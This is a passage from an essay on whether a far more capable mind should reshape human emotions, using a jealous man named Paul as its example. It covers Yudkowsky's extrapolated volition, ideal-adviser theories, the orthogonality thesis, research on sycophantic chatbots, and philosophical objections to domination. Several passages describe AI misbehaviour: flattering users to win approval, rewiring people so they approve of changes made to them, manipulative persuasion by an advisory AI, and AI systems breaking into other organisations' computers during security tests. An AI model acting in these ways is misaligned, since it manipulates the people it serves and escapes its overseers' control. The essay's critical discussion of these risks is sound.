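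### Twenty-six adjustments

In the second of his 2009 essays, Yudkowsky describes what the mind would do. It comes to four jobs:

1. Untangle the pattern of connections in the person's brain.
2. Foresee what each possible change would lead to.
3. Work out what those results would mean by the person's own values.
4. Make each change gradually, while adjusting the parts of the brain that depend on it and the parts that depend on those.

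The engineer who tried to remove Paul's jealousy got stuck on the first job because he couldn't separate the jealousy from Paul's perceptiveness. A mind that could trace every connection might find a way to separate them. Yudkowsky adds that such a mind must not study Paul by simulating him in so much detail that the simulation becomes a new person.

We can't expect the mind to foresee everything. It could understand Paul's brain completely and still not know whether Ruth will change jobs next year. But it would know much more than Paul, who can only imagine a calm evening with a film.

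On the third job, the mind has an advantage over Paul that doesn't depend on intelligence. A treatment might change Paul's values, but it wouldn't change the mind, which could still judge the result by the values he had before. A good friend could do the same, but with less information.

To illustrate the fourth job, Yudkowsky imagines a change with five things that depend on it and twenty more that depend on those, for a total of 26 adjustments. Suppose that one wrong adjustment would spoil the result and that mistakes are independent. If each adjustment has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9²⁶, or about 6 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it rises to 77 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent to 97 per cent. Real brains tolerate some errors, so the real odds are probably better. But a surgeon who was excellent at single changes could still be dangerous at large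 ones. A later summary of *Changing Emotions* recommends going slowly and conservatively, even with superintelligent help.

### Skill without good will

A mind could do the first two jobs without caring about Paul. The parasite *Toxoplasma* changes a rodent's fear of cats more precisely than any doctor could, and the rodent gets eaten as a result. A far more capable mind that wanted something from Paul could rewire him just as precisely to provide it.

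A mind that only followed instructions could also do harm. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warns that an AI that had learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Suppose Paul told a more limited machine to make him content. The easiest way might be to remove his ability to be discontented, so he would not object to the change afterwards.

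Good will without much skill is more familiar. Paul's mother may want the best for him and not know how to make him less jealous, but the worst she is likely to do is give him bad advice. A mind that could rewire his brain would probably succeed in changing him as it intended, so it would need to be much clearer about what it wanted for him.

### What Fred would want

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what such a mind should want. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is still to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

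The AI would also consider what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's next example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

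A Fred without hatred would disapprove of hatred, while a Fred with more of it might be delighted that Steve was dead. Yudkowsky can prefer the Fred without hatred because today's Fred already wants to hate less. So the AI's answer depends on the wishes it starts from. A husband who believes that any real man is jealous may wish he were more jealous, and the AI would move him further toward jealousy unless better information changed his mind.

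A comment on an essay by the blogger crazy88 and a co-author explains how an AI might work out someone's volition. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates what he values from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If he reaches for a glass of bleach he thinks is water, the AI can tell he wants water. Jealousy is harder to handle this way. Paul already believes Ruth is faithful, yet he still feels threatened by her dinner. The AI would have to decide whether that feeling was a mistake to correct or part of what he values.

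Yudkowsky also considers how far the AI should extrapolate. He calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree after hearing the explanation, medium if he would first need a long education, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible. Some wishes are muddled, which means they contradict each other, as when Paul wants to lose his jealousy but also treasures it. Others have too much spread, so nobody can predict what the person would want.

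The AI should need more confidence to act on a distant self's "yes" than on its "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but may not be a good reason to fill our lives with it. By the same rule, the AI might refuse to delete Paul's capacity for jealousy because a much wiser Paul would probably regret it, but it would need more than a probable "yes" to give him a new emotion. If the answer is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

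Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole, not to act as a personal adviser to Paul. It was meant to find out what kind of AI, if any, people would want. If they wanted to go on living under its guidance, he thought it should set a few simple background rules and leave the details of people's lives to them. He was tentative about the idea and wrote that he might abandon it within a year.

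### Advice from Lonnie-Plus

An AI that treated only Paul would need to know what Paul would want. Philosophers have long discussed a similar question, which crazy88 and a co-author trace to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered defining a man's good as what he would want if he could accurately foresee the consequences of everything he might do.

Railton (1986) developed an influential version of this idea in *Moral Realism*. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton also imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Philosophers call someone like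 Lonnie-Plus an ideal adviser.

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place, because the two men have different needs. For example, a woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them.

Paul-Plus would know everything Ruth and her colleague said at dinner. He would also know what each treatment would do to Paul and how the following years would feel. He might want Paul to be less jealous but keep the capacity for jealousy, or he might want Paul to get rid of that capacity. Paul can't ask him, because Paul-Plus doesn't exist, but a mind with a good enough model of Paul might be able to work out what Paul-Plus would advise.

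Railton defines what is good for a person, which may not be morally good. He accepts that some people may need distasteful things to flourish. Paul-Plus might therefore recommend a treatment that suited Paul very well and made Ruth miserable.

### Would Paul-Plus speak for Paul?

Paul-Plus might need to have lived without jealousy to know vividly what it is like. But living that way could change what he cares about, and then his advice would be no more reliable than the vampires' enthusiasm. Railton admits in a footnote that giving someone all this knowledge may alter the interests we are trying to discover.

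Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that people may have no reason to care what such an adviser wants for them. In a review, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser would have to empathise with the friends to understand how they feel. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

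Norlin replies that the objection counts only against advisers who know everything. An adviser who knew only as much as the woman could learn might be similar enough to her for the advice to matter. Beaulieu (1997) suggests counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation. This would help Paul, because he already wants to be less jealous, but it would help the tactless woman only if she wished she were kinder. Neither reply helps much with someone considering an entirely new emotion, since she may have no ideals about it and no way to learn what it is like without having it.

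Full information doesn't guarantee good will either. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that a man's fully informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the real man. We would suspect the informed self of perversity rather than conclude that hard work was good for the man. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the informed self was supposed to help us define. An engineer would face a similar difficulty if she hoped a mind would become kind to Paul just by learning all about him.

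Shemmer also imagines an adviser who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require. The adviser wants the real man to convert too, although that would be unreasonable from the real man's point of view. Shemmer therefore proposes that an adviser should give only advice he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the man has good reason to trust. He thinks a theory with such limits still doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being. But the rule could be a useful safeguard for Paul, who could ask the mind to explain its plan to Ruth or to a doctor he trusts.

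### A parliament of Pauls

Rosati's second objection is that nobody could judge very different lives fairly. A person can compare two flavours of ice cream because eating one doesn't change her taste for the other. But she would need to be one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathy and another to fully appreciate a life of indifference, and she might have no stable personality left to choose with.

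In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the whole approach "unworkable". crazy88 and the co-author discuss four of his objections. The first is that a person's idealised self at forty may disagree with his idealised self at sixty, and it isn't clear which to follow.

The next two objections concern amnesia. If people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can prejudice them about another, an adviser might have to forget each life before starting the next, then get all his memories back at the end. But remembering a jealous marriage along with a thousand other lives may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive him mad.

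Finally, an adviser who had lived a near-perfect life might think his ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a person might despair at the thought of having severe brain damage.

crazy88 and the co-author reply that an AI could simulate many versions of Paul, each developing in a different way, and let some of them vote and bargain with each other. No version would have to live every life, so nobody would need amnesia, and the vote would settle disagreements between versions. They think this answers three of Sobel's objections, but perhaps not the one about being better off dead. They add that a philosopher's definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, whereas an AI could make do with a reasonably accurate estimate.

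Somebody still has to choose the members of this parliament. Suppose it has 100 members, and those who have lost their jealousy vote to remove it while the rest vote against. Removal wins if 70 members have lost their jealousy and loses if only 30 have, though the members could be equally sincere and well informed in both cases. Pettigrew had much the same difficulty deciding how much weight to give a person's future selves, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously solve it.

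*On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to idealise a person, such as giving her all the relevant information, removing her biases, and letting representatives of different perspectives negotiate. If these methods gave different answers, a far more capable mind could carry out each method perfectly and still not know which answer should count.

### Does intelligence bring wisdom?

None of this would matter much if a sufficiently intelligent mind were bound to be good. Yudkowsky once thought it was. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he says his parents used to tell him maturity and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who said this didn't understand intelligence.

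Later someone asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and he dismissed the question as more of the same. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would surely be supremely moral. He now describes that answer as the real wrong turn. At sixteen he believed he only had to create a powerful mind that improved itself and send it on its way, and he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

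Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains what was wrong with it. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, and argues that almost every point on it represents a possible mind. The exceptions include very stupid minds, which may be unable to hold complicated goals, and clever minds that badly want to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. So a mind could be brilliant at predicting what would hurt Paul and use that knowledge either to protect him or to hurt him.

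A brilliant mind might discover moral truths and still not act on them. Railton believes there are such truths, but he doubts that everyone who knew them would have a reason to act on them. He borrows a character called Knave from the philosopher David Hume. Knave understands justice perfectly well and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but he doesn't care about justice. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly what was good for Paul and care just as little.

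*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, argues that intelligence and wisdom can't be separated. It claims that a mind that recognises the efficiency of a honeycomb must also recognise what is valuable in ethics, because both are kinds of pattern recognition. Such a mind, the essay argues, would preserve humanity because it would see the value of complex systems.

Hexagonal cells save wax, but this gives a mind a reason to build them only if it wants to save wax. Even if the argument were right, it wouldn't help Paul much. His jealousy is part of a complex system too, so a mind that valued complexity might preserve it whether or not it was good for him.

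The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. People might build a highly intelligent mind that was also kind, and its intelligence would then help it be kind effectively. But they couldn't infer its kindness from its intelligence.

### When anyone can be anything

A far more capable mind might have both the skill and the good will to change emotions well. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem and people can reshape their own bodies and minds as they like. He calls these people autopotent. Even though they no longer have to ask whether a change would work, they still have to decide which changes to make.

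A woman in this world who worried that endless leisure would bore her could remove her capacity for boredom. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life, and only the feeling is so easy to fix. If she spent a century happily counting blades of grass, we could still ask whether grass deserved so much attention. Kahane would probably say that she had an excellent hedonic reason to make the change, but that her fascination didn't fit its object.

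The book also contains a story about a rich man who leaves his fortune for the benefit of a portable heater. The trustees can't consult the heater, or an idealised version of it, because it has no wants, and they end up giving it a mind. Unlike the heater, people who wanted an emotion that nobody had ever had would at least have values to start from. But even a very capable mind might learn little from those values about whether the new emotion would be good for them.

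### Chatbots that comfort and flatter

Some people already ask AI systems for help with their feelings. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned how much people used it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the researchers also couldn't tell how people would have felt without one.

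A second trial from 2025 tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers designed to provide therapy. Its 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Some of the difference may have come from participants expecting to improve, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. Still, the result suggests that people can benefit from a machine that has a clear purpose and human supervision.

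Myra Cheng and her colleagues studied flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. In the 2025 version, they compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated these answers more highly and trusted the flattering model more.

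If Paul asked such a chatbot about Ruth's dinner, it might tell him that anyone would be jealous, and he might go back to it the following week. Companies can make this worse by training their models on users' approval. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

None of these studies tests Yudkowsky's claim. The chatbots could talk to people but couldn't trace the connections in a brain or adjust twenty-six parts of it together. The studies lasted weeks at most, and nobody in them gained or lost a kind of emotion. Therabot's success doesn't show that a far more capable mind would be kind. Nor can we infer from the flattery that such a mind would flatter people, because a system that learns to win approval has a different aim from one that acts on what people would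 want after reflection. But Cheng's participants put more trust in the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. If people felt the same way about a far more capable mind, their trust would be poor evidence that it wished them well.

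## What are the objections to leaving human nature to a more powerful agent?

Some critics object to letting a far more capable mind change human emotions because it might not wish people well or might misunderstand them. Better engineering would weaken these objections. Other critics would object even if the mind were competent, kind and right about what would make people's lives go well, because they think no agent should have that much say over what everyone else feels.

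### Leaving the means to a servant

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, warned in 1984 against giving a servant a goal and leaving it to choose the means. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes his argument that the more methods the servant can use, the more ways things can go wrong, and that we may not realise it has misread our goal until it is too late to turn back.

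If Paul asks a therapist to stop him being jealous, she can talk to him and set him exercises. A mind that could rewire people would have many more options. It could stop the jealousy by making Paul indifferent to Ruth, or by making Ruth dislike company.

Minsky also thought that our goals themselves are ambiguous, not just hard to put into words. Paul wants to lose his jealousy but also treasures it as proof that he loves Ruth, so even a servant who read his mind perfectly would not find one consistent wish to carry out.

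Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and does exactly what people tell it. In some Jewish folk tales, a golem follows orders in the same way, with results nobody intended. If someone told the genie to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If someone told it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because people's current desires conflict, both with each other and with other people's. The philosopher David Chalmers has similarly warned that an advanced AI might fulfil our values by changing them.

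But a more capable mind needn't take requests so literally. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is meant to get Fred his diamond even if he asks for the wrong box, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this general kind as promising. Such a mind could notice that Paul was ambivalent and leave his jealousy alone until he had decided.

This is a good answer to the genie, but it depends on people building a mind with the right aim. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, which the developers had not intended. These incidents show that developers can't yet count on an AI to stay within its instructions, though none of them involved changing anyone's emotions.

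The worst mistake would be one that nobody wanted to correct. If the agent's changes left people lying on the ground, they would be perfectly satisfied, because the changes would also make them approve of their condition. If the agent treated only volunteers at first, their friends and relatives might notice that something was wrong, but they wouldn't notice in time if the fault took decades to appear.

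### The kind master

Another objection applies even if the more powerful agent makes no mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never gives him an order. The slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him, so he has to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it.

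In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants, but the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her whenever he likes. A mind that could rewire anyone would have more power over Paul than Torvald has over Nora, because Torvald can't make Nora glad that he has forbidden her something.

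Paul couldn't escape this power by turning down the mind's help, because the mind could change him whether he asked or not. Pettit's objection would therefore apply as soon as the mind existed, even if it never changed anyone's emotions.

Someone who trusted the mind could reply that, unlike Torvald, it would never act on a whim, because people would have built it to do only what they would want on reflection. Pettit accepts that interference isn't domination if you control it yourself. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and tell him to return it only at a day's notice, he is following your instructions when he refuses you a whisky tonight.

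Giving a more powerful mind control over human nature may be harder to reverse than giving someone a key, which you can ask for today and have back tomorrow. If people couldn't change the mind's instructions once it was running, the first generation would have controlled it only briefly, and their grandchildren wouldn't control it at all. If people could change the instructions, a mistake would be less dangerous, but whoever had the right to change them would have power over everyone else.

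Domination may also be worth accepting for the sake of something else. A woman in unbearable distress might reasonably prefer a kind master to no help at all. Pettit's argument shows that she would give up some freedom, but not that that freedom is worth more than relief.

### A childhood someone else designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries more about people who, unlike the woman in distress, can't decide for themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he discusses parents who choose their child's genes.

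Suppose parents choose genes for musical talent, and their daughter wants to be a farmer. A child can usually argue with her parents' hopes for her as she grows up, and eventually ignore them. Habermas thinks she can't argue in the same way with a plan they built into her body before she was born. She may feel that she is only partly the author of her own life. She and her parents would also never be quite equal, because she could never design them in return. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can assume the child would agree to it.

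The usual reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses her own genes. A girl born musical by chance didn't choose her talent any more than a girl whose parents chose it for her, and either can become a farmer. Habermas would answer that only the second girl's talent reflects someone else's plans for her. This matters only if those plans limit her, and a talent she is free to ignore seems to limit her very little.

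The objection is stronger when the designer chooses emotions. The girl could choose not to play her violin. But if a powerful mind had made her cheerful and trusting before she was born, she would use those same feelings to decide whether she minded. The mind could offer to change her back when she was eighteen, but the feelings it had given her would also influence her answer.

None of this is a strong reason not to help Paul, an adult who has asked for the change. But if he has a daughter one day, she may grow up, without having asked for it, among people who have all had their jealousy removed.

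### Gifts and raw material

The American philosopher Michael Sandel agrees with Habermas that parents shouldn't design their children, but for a different reason. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objects to what he calls the drive to mastery, the wish to remake human nature to suit our purposes. He thinks this drive stops us from seeing our abilities and our children as gifts, and that parents learn humility from having children whose traits they can't choose.

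Sandel also expects people to become less generous. We help the unlucky partly because nobody deserves their natural gifts. If everyone could choose their temperament, Ruth's gloomy friend might get less sympathy, since people would wonder why she hadn't had her gloom removed.

The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that there is nothing wrong with wanting control if we use it for good ends. Doctors have spent centuries trying to master disease, and few people think they should have accepted smallpox instead. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal health instead of improving on it. But the case of the German patient with the brain stimulator showed that it can be hard to say where treatment ends and improvement begins.

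Sandel's objection may not apply to Paul if he leaves his emotions to a wiser mind, since he would be giving up control and might even call that humility. Sandel could answer that the wiser mind would then be seeking mastery over Paul. If so, Paul can't satisfy both Sandel and Pettit just by taking more or less control of his emotions. Sandel would want him to accept some things about himself that he didn't choose, while Pettit would want to be sure that nobody else could choose them for him.

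### Help that leaves you nothing to do

Yudkowsky shares some of these worries. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice to writers on imagining a good future, he says that citizens should not be the pawns of more powerful gods, "still less their sculpted material".

Yudkowsky explains why in another essay, *Free to Optimize*. When someone helps you, they push your future in roughly the direction you were already pushing it. A human helper leaves you plenty to do, because she can't foresee or control much. A far more capable mind could help so well that your own choices didn't affect the result. You might also stop trying if you knew it would always rescue you, as some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund do. The mind could hide its help, but Yudkowsky says we are allowed to want to steer our own lives, not just to believe that we do.

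He gives the example of an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned almost all the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares it with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do:

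| | You work as usual | You do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI that always gives you $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives you far more money but interferes less with your life, because every dollar you earn leaves you a dollar richer.

A mind could do the same with feelings. Suppose it kept Paul's contentment at 7 out of 10. It would do nothing if he apologised to Ruth after a quarrel and felt better, but if he sulked, it would raise his mood until he felt just as good. Even if it hardly ever had to act, Paul's behaviour would no longer affect how he felt.

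Yudkowsky considers the objection that it shouldn't matter how the AI decided to hand over the $250, since you get the same amount either way. He replies that sometimes we care only about the result, as when someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it, but we also care about how we get through our own lives. A reader's simpler answer is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This seems right, because it explains the difference between the two AIs without our having to look inside either one.

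In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky hopes that a superintelligence will help people change. This is compatible with the objections above if the person chooses the direction and the superintelligence supplies the knowledge and skill. A surgeon who removes a man's cataracts gives him more control over his life, as long as she doesn't also decide what he should look at. Yudkowsky also advises changing people's surroundings before changing their minds, and preferring small mental changes to big ones.

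Some of the conflict remains. Suppose the mind could make Paul less jealous in two ways. It foresees that after one he will stay with Ruth, and after the other he will leave her in ten years and be happy. Whichever it picks, it will decide much more than he asked it to. It could follow a rule that ignores such consequences, such as always making the smallest change that works. Or it could tell Paul what it foresees and let him choose. That would respect his control over his life, but he might find the choice hard to discuss with Ruth.

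### The aliens' offer

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, also from 2009, is about people offered help they don't want. He wrote it partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and take days to die, and believe this is right. The Superhappies have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles among themselves. They also feel other creatures' suffering as their own, so they can't bear how the humans or the Babyeaters live.

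The Superhappies are far more advanced than the humans and think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast. They could simply impose their own way of life, but they propose a compromise in which all three species change:

| Species | What would change |
|---|---|
| Humans | They would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and gain the Superhappies' way of sharing thoughts during sex. They would also have extra babies and eat most of them before they became conscious. |
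| Superhappies | They would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, including humour, and make art that humans like. They would also eat most of their extra babies before they became conscious. |
| Babyeaters | They would lose the same kinds of suffering as humans. Their children would no longer be conscious when their parents ate them. |

Akon, the humans' leader, protests that people have chosen to live with pain. He points out that the Superhappies choose it too, since they suffer when others do and would presumably think less of themselves if they didn't. Their spokeswoman answers that they have never needed to remove this sympathetic suffering, but would if they met a species they couldn't repair. She adds that human children don't share the adults' philosophy, and that a child in pain just wants it to stop and doesn't think about what it means.

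Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, Akon accepts and the Superhappies transform humanity. Many people kill themselves before the change, and some kill their children too. Akon lives happily afterward. In the other, which Yudkowsky calls the true ending, an adviser on the ship knocks Akon out and takes command. The crew blow up a star to cut off the aliens' route to Earth, killing most of the fifteen billion people who live near the star.

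### Is it just what they are used to?

The crew refuse because they think the change would make them less than human. That could be status quo bias. We can check with the reversal test, by imagining people who had never known bodily pain, embarrassment or heartbreak, and who already had another way of noticing injuries. If a visitor offered them all three, they would surely turn down the pain. So the crew's wish to keep bodily pain looks like little more than habit, provided the Superhappies could supply a substitute that warned of injuries equally well.

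Embarrassment is harder to judge. A man who tells a cruel joke at a party and sees nobody laugh learns from his embarrassment, and his friends learn from his red face that he is sorry. The visitor could give people other ways to learn these things, but they might reasonably ask what those would be like before deciding. Heartbreak is harder still. If Strawson is right that the people we love must be able to hurt us, anyone who gave up heartbreak would give up part of loving someone, and even people who have never had their hearts broken would have a reason to refuse.

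The crew's horror isn't a reliable guide to whether a change would be bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that Benjamin Franklin would find parts of our world disgusting and frightening, even though life has improved since the eighteenth century. A better future would probably shock us too. But he also warns against concluding that an idea is right because it is shocking, since most possible changes would make things worse.

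Later generations' approval isn't much of a guide either. The humans in Yudkowsky's story are horrified by what the aliens want, but they have legalised rape, and Akon can't understand why anyone ever objected. The adviser, who is more than five hundred years old, remembers when it was a crime. He and others of his age nearly tried to overthrow the government over the change.

Some readers would accept the offer. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that the usual objections to a life of bliss don't apply to the Superhappies, because they have friends, make discoveries and are keen to meet strangers. This is fair, and it makes them more like the cheerful people Pearce describes than like someone with an electrode in his pleasure centre. But *Fun theory* lists love, learning and challenge among the things people need as well as pleasure, and warns against maximising one of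 them at the expense of the rest. The Superhappies still put pleasure first, since they agree to enjoy more complicated pleasures only if their total pleasure doesn't fall much.

They also may not understand people well enough to change them. Their first message showed childbirth as a prolonged pleasure, because it is for them. When they announce that humans must give up pain, they admit they are still trying to work out how people can prefer pleasure and yet defend pain. *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* makes a similar complaint about the humans, who may be about to blow up a star and kill fifteen billion people over a misunderstanding. One reply is that the story is about values that really do conflict, so this complaint avoids the question. That is a fair defence of the story, but anyone who faced such an offer in real life would have to ask whether both sides had understood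 it before acting.

The humans' best reason to refuse the plan is that nobody has given them the option of saying no. When one officer rejects it, another points out that the aliens weren't offering that choice. Someone who would happily give up heartbreak could still object to having a stronger species take it away. The Superhappies are generous, and they would probably have proposed the same deal if they had been weaker, but they are still acting as the humans' masters.

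The aliens' point about children is harder to answer. Even if adults may refuse for themselves, it doesn't follow that they may refuse for a ten-year-old who is crying over a broken finger. Habermas's exception for serious disease might allow the aliens to help her, since we can assume she would agree. But they could stop her pain without removing her capacity for embarrassment or heartbreak, and she may not have an opinion about losing those until she is older.

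### One standard for everyone

After the change in the first ending, all three species find the aliens' ships beautiful, because the Superhappies have adjusted their own tastes to overlap with the others'. This is considerate, but it leaves the universe with fewer ideas of beauty.

One agent that applied a single standard to everyone could have the same effect on emotions. People with different temperaments often make up for each other's faults. An anxious climber checks the ropes, and her reckless friend gets them both to try the mountain. If the agent gave both of them the level of anxiety that is best for an average person, each might do better when climbing alone, but they might do worse as a pair. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society also needs different "experiments of living", because people can find out which ways of life are good only if somebody tries them.

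Variety also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose any plan for improving people's emotions has a 1 per cent chance of containing a terrible flaw. If one mind applies one plan to everyone, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone suffers. If 100 equally large communities each follow a different plan, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one community suffers. On average, the same number of people suffer in both cases. But with 100 plans, there will almost certainly be people elsewhere who can see what has happened, even if those who suffer have come to approve of it.

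A competent and kind mind could reply that it would never treat everyone alike. It could make Paul less jealous and leave his neighbour as he is, if that suited each of them. It might even protect variety better than people choosing for themselves would. Given the choice, most parents might pick a cheerful, confident child, and within a few generations hardly any melancholy people would be left. Some variety, such as severe depression, also isn't worth keeping.

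This reply addresses the worry that people would become too similar, but it helps less with mistakes. The mind might allow a thousand temperaments, but it would have approved every one, so a blind spot in its judgement would affect them all.

### An adviser who can't act

Perhaps people could get the mind's help without giving it so much power, by building one that could only answer questions. Paul would ask it what would happen if he lost his jealousy, decide for himself, and find a doctor to make the change. The mind would have no power to rewire him, which would answer much of Pettit's objection.

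An adviser can still have a great deal of influence. If it knew Paul well enough to predict which sentence would persuade him, it could get him to choose almost anything. The adviser in *Three Worlds Collide* has sworn never to lead, but he is the only person on the ship allowed to carry a stun weapon, and he uses it in the second ending.

Advice about deep changes would also be hard to separate from action. If Paul's treatment required 26 delicate adjustments, his surgeon might have to follow the mind's instructions without understanding them, and the mind would in effect be performing the operation. An adviser is more useful for smaller decisions. It could tell Paul that he would probably miss his jealousy, or that an evening class with Ruth would do him more good than a treatment, and he could check this advice without having his brain altered.

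### The right to say no

A second safeguard would be to let the mind make each change only if Paul agreed to it. This veto, which the Superhappies refused to give humanity, would let people with different values make different choices.

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky warns that extra options don't always help people, even if they "can always just say no". Someone who could skip a challenge at any time might find it less worthwhile, and someone who was always being offered a dangerous pleasure would have to resist it every time.

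Suppose the mind offers Paul permanent bliss every morning. He doesn't want it, but on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will be miserable enough to say yes. Over ten years, there is about a 97 per cent chance that he will say yes at least once, and a single yes is permanent. If he had to confirm his decision a month later, and his mood then were independent of his mood on the first day, the chance would fall to less than 0.5 per cent. If he really did want bliss, he would only have to wait an extra month.

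Yudkowsky suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the harder its lock should be to open. By the time people could open it, they would know enough to understand what was behind it. This fits his view that people should grow into large changes, but it would be cruel to someone who badly needed a change and wasn't clever enough to unlock it.

Paul's veto also protects only Paul. If everyone he knows gives up heartbreak, he can keep his own, but he will be the only one among them who is hurt when a relationship ends. A child too young to use a veto would need someone else to use it for her.

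### Rules instead of a manager

Yudkowsky prefers a third arrangement. In *Free to Optimize*, he suggests that a powerful mind could give people a world with better rules and then leave them to run their own lives. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying for gravity to make an exception. He compares this with the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions. A judge might sometimes do better by ignoring precedent, but people can plan their lives only if they know what the law will be.

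One such rule might limit how bad pain can get. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which touching a hot stove still gives you a blister, but a two-second lapse of attention can't put you in a wheelchair for the rest of your life. Another rule might forbid changing someone else's emotions without their consent, or make every change wear off after a year unless the person renews it. Paul could still be jealous, quarrel with Ruth and make up with her. He would know in advance what the rules would do for him, and the mind wouldn't adjust his evening to make it turn out well.

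A reader of the essay doubts that such rules could be as simple as gravity. Enforcing a ban on unbearable pain requires judging which pain is unbearable, so an alien mind would control the world after all. The reply in the discussion is that judges' thinking is complicated too, but we can usually predict it because we think in much the same way. A mind far more capable than ours might be much harder to predict.

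Fixed rules also preserve their writers' mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and that even a single rule can be impossible to keep. A machine ordered never to harm anyone cannot obey if every option, including doing nothing, would harm somebody. A rule that every change wears off after a year would protect Paul from a hasty decision, but it might also return a woman to severe depression when she was too ill to renew her treatment.

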